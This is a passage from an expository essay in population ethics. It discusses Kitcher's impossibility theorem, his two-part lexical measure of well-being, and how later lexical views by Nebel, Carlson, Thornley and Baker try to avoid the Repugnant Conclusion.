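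But the populations in the first and last rows are the same size, and everyone in the last is better off, so the last is better, which is a contradiction.

The fourth row needs a slightly longer argument. A population of *p* people at 100 is at least as good as one of *p* + *q* + *m* people at 4, which is at least as good as the unequal population in the last row. So adding the people at 3 to the *p* very good lives is no improvement. If adding the *q* + 1 people at 4 were worse than adding the people at 3, it would make the population worse. But then adding the larger number of people at 3 would have to be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption.

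Arrhenius uses a condition on equality where Kitcher uses DVA. Kitcher's theorem does not rule out Sider's formula or the formula with the jump at 50, because both violate DVA, but they also violate Arrhenius's condition. With the jump, for example, one life at 50 and one at 1 are worth 50.5 together, while two lives at 49 are worth about 0.99.

Kitcher, who saw the theorem before publication, rejects the last condition because he prefers adding a single life just below zero to adding enough barely good ones. His claim that nobody who finds the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant should be tempted by the condition is too strong. People can believe that barely good lives never add up to much but also do no harm, in which case adding them is better than adding even a slightly bad life. Kitcher's claim is convincing only to someone who already accepts something like DVA.

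Arrhenius doesn't discuss Kitcher in *Future Generations*, but he answers Erik Carlson, who had made much the same objection. Arrhenius suspects that the objection depends on a tendency to think of lives barely worth living as bad for the people who live them, which they are not. The same suspicion applies to DVA. He then concedes that there may be reasons to resist his condition in some cases, and replaces it with a weaker one. The weaker condition requires only that for *some* number of lives at *some* negative level, adding any number of good lives would be at least as good as adding those bad ones. A billion lives of torture would meet this requirement. Kitcher's example of a single life just below zero doesn't count against the weaker condition, and his complaint that critical levels rank decent lives below billions of people in agony suggests that he would accept it.

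Arrhenius proves another theorem from the weaker condition, but strengthens some of the other conditions to compensate. One of them requires that a slight loss for one better-off person can be outweighed if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level. The theorem also doesn't assume that any two populations can be ranked against each other, which the article needed to assume. For someone who doubts DVA, this theorem is a better argument than Kitcher's that the search for a formula will fail. Arrhenius (2017) still reports that even minimal conditions are surprisingly difficult to satisfy.

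### Kitcher's later doubts about puzzle cases

All of these principles rest on judgements about imaginary cases, and Kitcher later became sceptical of such judgements. In *The Lure of the Peak*, a review of Parfit's *On What Matters*, Kitcher (2012) objected that Parfit treats short invented stories like experiments. He argued that there are no standards for judging a puzzle case well, as there are for making scientific observations, and no way of telling when a person's favourite theory has shaped the verdict. When lecturers ask an audience about such a case, he says, only the partisans of some theory answer confidently, and everyone else sits in uncomfortable silence.

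His main example is Bridge, in which you can save several people from a train only by dropping someone onto the track by remote control. Anyone really in that position would look for another way to stop the train, but that isn't an option in the story, so we can't use our ordinary skills of judgement.

He didn't direct any of this at population ethics. The same review praises the part of *Reasons and Persons* that contains the Repugnant Conclusion as the book's "crowning achievement". The complaint about Bridge also doesn't apply well here, because we are only comparing outcomes, not deciding whether to stop a train.

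The complaint about standards does apply to Kitcher. His principles depend on cases involving SuperFrance, spare galaxies and coughing at concerts, and in 2000 he already explained away one disagreement by saying that his opponents must be swayed by a commitment to averaging. They could say something similar about him. DVA is especially open to this complaint because careful people disagree about the verdict behind it, and Parfit's own view seems to have depended on how poor the extra lives were.

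The theorem remains valid whatever we think of the cases, because it only shows that the principles can't all be true. To conclude that no acceptable formula exists, we also need good reasons to believe each principle. If judgements about cases are weak evidence, it is reasonable to drop the least secure principle and keep looking for a formula. But the total view then looks better too, because the main objection to it is what it implies about an imaginary population of 10²⁰ people.

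Kitcher's review also contains a reason to distrust formulas that doesn't depend on puzzle cases. In his view, people developed ethics to live together, and it progresses by solving problems as they come up, with no final theory to reach. If he is right, there was never much reason to expect a formula for the value of every possible population.

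## The view that the quality of a life is not a single number

Kitcher ends his paper by wondering whether he went wrong at the start, when he gave each life a single score. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means any positive number, however small, exceeds any other if you add it to itself enough times. So 999 losses of 0.1 take a life from 100 down to 0.1, and his proof depends on such a descent. He doubts that the quality of a life works this way. A cough at a concert makes a life slightly worse, but perhaps no number of coughs could turn a life full of love and achievement into one barely worth living.

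### Kitcher's two-part measure

Kitcher suggests splitting quality into two parts. One covers important things such as relationships, achievements and the appreciation of beauty, and the other covers trivia such as traffic and digestion. If the important part were also a real number, the same proof would apply to it, so he gives it only two possible values. A life scores 1 if it goes well in the important ways and −1 if it doesn't, plus a separate score from 0 to 100 for trivia.

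We rank populations by the number of flourishing lives minus the number of other lives. If two populations tie, the one with more total trivial good is better. This is a lexical ordering, like alphabetical order. A population of N people, n of whom flourish, has the value (2n − N, ΣT), where ΣT is the sum of the trivial scores.

The table ranks eight populations from best to worst. In a pair such as (1, 100), the first number is a life's important score and the second is its trivial score.

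| Population | Flourishing lives minus the rest | Total trivia |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion and one lives at (1, 0) | 10 billion and one | 0 |
| 10 billion at (1, 100) | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| One at (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 10 billion at (1, 100) and 10 billion at (−1, 100) | 0 | 2 trillion |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| One at (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Two at (−1, 100) | −2 | 200 |
| 1 trillion at (−1, 100) | −1 trillion | 100 trillion |

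The formula blocks the Repugnant Conclusion because a trillion people with every trivial good and nothing important score −1 trillion, and adding more of them lowers the score further. Kitcher does accept a similar conclusion, that enough flourishing lives with minor annoyances would be better than a smaller number without them. He sees nothing repugnant in this, since everyone in both populations flourishes. But on his formula, a single extra flourishing life is enough to make up for ten billion flourishing people losing every trivial comfort they have.

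The results for lives that don't flourish are worse. Adding one wretched life at (−1, 0) ranks above adding two pleasant but empty ones at (−1, 100), because comfort only breaks ties. The formula has no lower score for agony, so the wretched life could be constant torture. Kitcher rejected critical levels partly because they rank decent lives below lives of intense suffering, and his own formula can do the same. It also ranks one flourishing life above ten billion flourishing lives alongside ten billion pleasant, empty ones, which looks a lot like the Ludicrous Conclusion. He could reply that flourishing and empty lives differ by much more than some traffic, but the ranking is still hard to accept.

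Kitcher originally gave a 0 to lives that don't flourish. In response to a talk on these ideas, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander pointed out that adding people with pleasant, empty lives to a population of flourishing people who do badly in trivial ways would then count as an improvement. The added people would leave the first component unchanged and raise the total of trivia. Kitcher agreed that this result was implausible and changed the 0 to −1.

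He may have conceded too quickly. If the newcomers' lives are worth living, this is mere addition, and Alexander's objection is most persuasive to someone who already accepts something like DVA. The −1 also produces both of the bad rankings above.

Kitcher says his proposal "may just be a formal solution". He doesn't know whether it would survive cases as imaginative as Parfit's, or whether it could handle more dimensions.

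The pairs aren't essential to the proposal. We could score lives that don't flourish from 0 to 100 and flourishing ones from 200 to 300, and every life would have a single number, in the same order as before. The proof would still fail, because no series of small steps can cross the gap between 100 and 200. So the proposal depends on such a gap between flourishing lives and the rest, and Kitcher offers little evidence for one beyond the thought that coughs don't add up to a wasted life.

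### Nebel's thresholds

Later theories have a similar structure but draw little on Kitcher. In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) borrows Kitcher's division of goods into important and trivial, but notes that Kitcher neither endorses nor defends the strategy.

Nebel keeps the total view's central idea that more well-being is better and drops only the assumption that well-being is a single quantity. We total the important and trivial goods in a population separately, then compare populations by their pairs of totals. A life barely worth living has no important goods and a few trivial ones, so adding one makes a population slightly better, whereas on Kitcher's formula it makes the population worse. But no number of such lives is better than a population of excellent ones.

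The same approach handles a puzzle about a single life. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of knowledge, virtue and love with an oyster-like life that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. Nebel thinks a good theory should avoid both this conclusion and the Repugnant Conclusion for the same reason.

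On a strict lexical ordering, however, one excellent life is better than any number of mediocre ones, which Nebel finds too extreme. It seems more plausible that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones, but that one excellent life isn't. This position is hard to maintain if all populations are comparable. Suppose one excellent life isn't better than a million mediocre ones. Then the million are at least as good as the one. If people who exist either way make no difference to the comparison, we can replace ten billion excellent lives one at a time, each with a million mediocre ones, and the resulting 10¹⁶ mediocre lives are at least as good as the original ten billion excellent ones.

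Nebel therefore denies that all populations are comparable. An advantage in important goods outweighs any amount of trivial goods only if the advantage is above a threshold. A smaller advantage outweighs trivial losses up to a fixed ratio, and if the losses exceed that ratio, neither population is better. Suppose that an excellent life contains one unit of important good, a mediocre life contains one unit of trivial good, the threshold is 1,000 and the ratio is 1,000 to one.

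| Excellent lives | Number of mediocre lives they beat |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 999 |
| 1,000 | Up to 999,999 |
| 1,001 | Any number |

This is much less extreme than Kitcher's ordering, but there is still a jump at the end, where one more excellent life removes the limit. Nebel allows the thresholds to be vague, so this need not happen at a definite number. A bigger worry is that Nebel has since developed "serious doubts" about whether incomparability of this kind is possible. Without such incomparability, the view reduces to the strict ordering.

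### How Carlson escapes Arrhenius's sixth theorem

Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, uses a strict lexical ordering to answer Arrhenius's sixth theorem, which Arrhenius considers his strongest. Carlson assigns each life two whole numbers, one for higher goods and one for lower goods, and either can be negative. Very good lives have plenty of higher goods, and barely good lives have only lower ones. Two lives differ slightly only if they have the same amount of higher goods. Carlson orders populations by their totals. His draft cites Parfit and James Griffin for the underlying idea and doesn't mention Kitcher.

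Arrhenius proved that no ranking can meet the five conditions in the table. Carlson's theory meets all of them.

| Condition | Why the theory meets it |
|---|---|
| If everyone in an equal population is better off than anyone in another of the same size, the first is better. | Its total is higher. |
| Raising enough people from barely good lives to very good ones makes up for a slight loss to someone else. | The loss is in lower goods and the gain is in higher goods. |
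| Raising enough worse-off people to a better-off person's new level makes up for that person's slight loss. | The loss is in lower goods, so enough gains of either kind outweigh it. |
| For some number of bad lives, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding the bad ones. | Good lives raise the total and bad ones lower it. |
| For some number of very bad lives, adding enough very good lives is at least as good as adding the very bad ones with any number of barely good ones. | Barely good lives can't make up for the higher goods that very bad lives subtract. |

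Arrhenius's proof applies the two conditions about slight losses repeatedly, until someone has gone from a very good life to a very bad one. This requires a finite sequence of levels, each only slightly above the next, and Carlson's theory doesn't have one. Every level has another immediately below it, so there is no visible gap, but from (2, 1) you can go down to (2, 0), (2, −1), (2, −2) and so on forever without reaching (1, 1).

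In 2018, Teruji Thomas published a similar theory and much the same criticism of Arrhenius. Neither theory satisfies a further condition that Arrhenius uses in two of his other theorems. In some cases this condition favours giving an enormous number of people one extra second of mild pleasure over raising a great many of them to the best lives imaginable. Carlson reasonably doubts that we should accept it.

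The sixth theorem still applies to Kitcher's formula if some of his pleasant, empty lives are worth living. Adding any number of bad lives counts as better than adding some larger number of pleasant, empty ones, which violates the condition about bad lives. Restoring the 0 he gave up after Alexander's objection would help, but he would also need negative scores for terrible lives.

### Whether small steps connect all lives

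Carlson's ladder never reaches the bottom because he assumes that slight differences leave the higher goods unchanged. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley tests this kind of assumption by describing lives instead of scoring them. He starts with a wonderful life and changes it slightly at each step, such as by adding a second of pain or removing a second spent with a friend. After a finite number of changes, the life is barely worth living.

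If enough lives at each stage were better than any given number of lives at the stage before, the Repugnant Conclusion would follow. Anyone who rejects it must therefore say that somewhere in the sequence, no number of the slightly worse lives is better than even one of the slightly better lives, though the two kinds of life might differ by only a second of pain. This again assumes that people who exist either way don't affect the comparison.

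If all populations are comparable, one of the slightly better lives is better than a trillion of the slightly worse ones. If they aren't, the incomparability is strange. In Thornley's sequence, adding more of the slightly worse lives can turn a worse population into an incomparable one, but never into a better one. Compare this with a choice between two jobs that have the same pay, where one takes 40 hours a week and the other takes a minute less. The longer job is worse. A raise for the longer job might make the two hard to compare, but a bigger raise would make it the better job.

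Defenders of lexical views reply that a small change in the description of a life can be a large change in its value. Nebel suggests that the large change might come where a life stops being autonomous or meaningful. Carlson suggests that a very good life may need a combination of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. On this view, more of the goods a life already has makes it slightly better, but only a new kind of good could make it very good, and that would be a big improvement.

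Thornley thinks this only hides the problem, and that seems right. Friendship and knowledge come in degrees, and it is hard to believe that a life gains so much the moment an acquaintance first counts as a friend.

Nebel's other reply is stronger. It seems odd to call one life excellent but not another that differs by a second, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no excellent lives. The sequence may be another heap paradox. Nebel adds that ordinary morality already gives great weight to vague matters, such as whether someone's consent was informed. Kitcher insisted that his proof was not a heap paradox, but even if he was right, his way of avoiding its conclusion leads to one. Vagueness can explain why we can't find the line, but it doesn't explain why so much should depend on which side of it a life falls.

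Chang offers a different way to block the argument in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*. Chang argues that in some stretch of the sequence of populations, neighbours are on a par, so we can no longer say that each is better than the last. Chang accepts that we sometimes don't know where this stretch begins or ends.

Thornley also argues that Archimedean views, including the total view, face the same kind of dilemma. If we add pain one second at a time to a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows, the life eventually stops being good. If all populations are comparable, any number of lives just before that point is better than any number just after it. Archimedeans can soften this conclusion by allowing for a range of neutral lives, which make a population neither better nor worse when added to it. But with a further assumption about how incomparability survives small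 changes, this implies that for any heaven and any hell, some number of neutral lives is not worse than the heaven and not better than the hell.

The parallel between zero and a lexical threshold isn't exact, at least for the total view. On that view, a life at 0.001 and a life at −0.001 are almost equally good, and one life at 0.001 is better than a billion at −0.001 only because the billion small harms add up. On a strict lexical view, one person's fall below the threshold is a loss that no amount of trivial good could outweigh. It is easier to explain why zero matters than why crossing the threshold would matter that much.

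### Risky choices

Even if no finite series of small steps connects good and bad lives, one connects different levels of risk. Thornley used this to rebuild Arrhenius's theorems in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021). The paper lists Kitcher both among those who present impossibility theorems and among those who offer lexical views.

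Going from a life with autonomy to one with only sensual pleasure may be a large loss, but a tiny increase in the risk of that change is surely only a slight loss. Thornley's example is an increase in probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of landing heads, flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would almost certainly never have landed heads.

Suppose that enough extra pleasure for other people always makes up for adding this much risk to one person's life. After 10¹⁰⁰ such trades, the fall is certain, but a finite amount of pleasure has made up for it. Thornley replaces both of Arrhenius's conditions about slight losses with versions that involve risk, and derives the contradiction again without any assumption about small steps between lives.

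A strict lexical theorist who goes by expected value has to say that no amount of mere pleasure, for any number of people, is worth a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ risk to one person's autonomy. This is very hard to believe. With Nebel's thresholds, if the expected loss of important goods is small and the pleasure is great enough, neither option is better and we may choose either. That still violates Thornley's conditions, but it is easier to accept.

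It has an odd consequence, though. Suppose two charities each have some chance of achieving something important, and a third is certain to do many people a trivial favour. We might have no duty to support either of the first two on its own but a duty to support both, because they pass the threshold only together. Nebel accepts this and compares it to promising two children a cookie each. Once you have broken the promise by eating one cookie, eating the other may not be a further wrong.

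### Bad lives

Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, raises a different problem. Baker mentions Kitcher only in a footnote listing proposals of this kind, and adds that not all of their authors endorse them. On the negative version of the Repugnant Conclusion, for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse. Lexical theorists usually want to avoid this too.

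Baker imagines a sequence of lives containing only pain. The first is long and agonising, and the last is one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or slightly less painful. To avoid the negative conclusion, lexical theorists must say that at some point in the sequence, no number of the milder lives would be worse than one of the slightly harsher lives before them. But ten billion lives that are terrible but not quite hellish are surely worse than one hellish life. This case is harder for lexical theorists than Thornley's, because these lives contain no friendship or autonomy that could disappear at the crucial point. They could say that agony is a different kind of pain, but Baker replies that even then the difference needn't be so enormous.

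Suppose they give in and keep the lexical ordering only for good lives. Baker then derives what he calls the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion, that some number of heavenly lives makes a population good however many hellish lives it also contains. The argument goes like this:

1. Enough heavenly lives are better than any number of barely good ones.
2. Enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of barely bad ones, so the heavenly lives can too.
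3. For any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.
4. The heavenly lives can therefore outweigh any number of hellish ones.

One way to avoid the problem is to say that no number of barely good lives can outweigh even one barely bad life. Baker finds this ad hoc, since lexical theorists themselves say that each barely good life makes the world better.

Another option is to accept the jump in the pain sequence and use a lexical ordering for both good and bad lives, as Carlson does. Baker thinks this is the most plausible lexical view, but it has trouble with mildly bad lives. In Carlson's theory, one life at (1, 0) and a trillion at (0, −1) have a total of (1, −1 trillion), which is above zero. One flourishing person therefore makes up for a trillion people whose lives aren't worth living. Kitcher's formula avoids this result because it counts each of the trillion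 people as −1, but it would also count them as −1 if they had pleasant lives and were glad to have been born.
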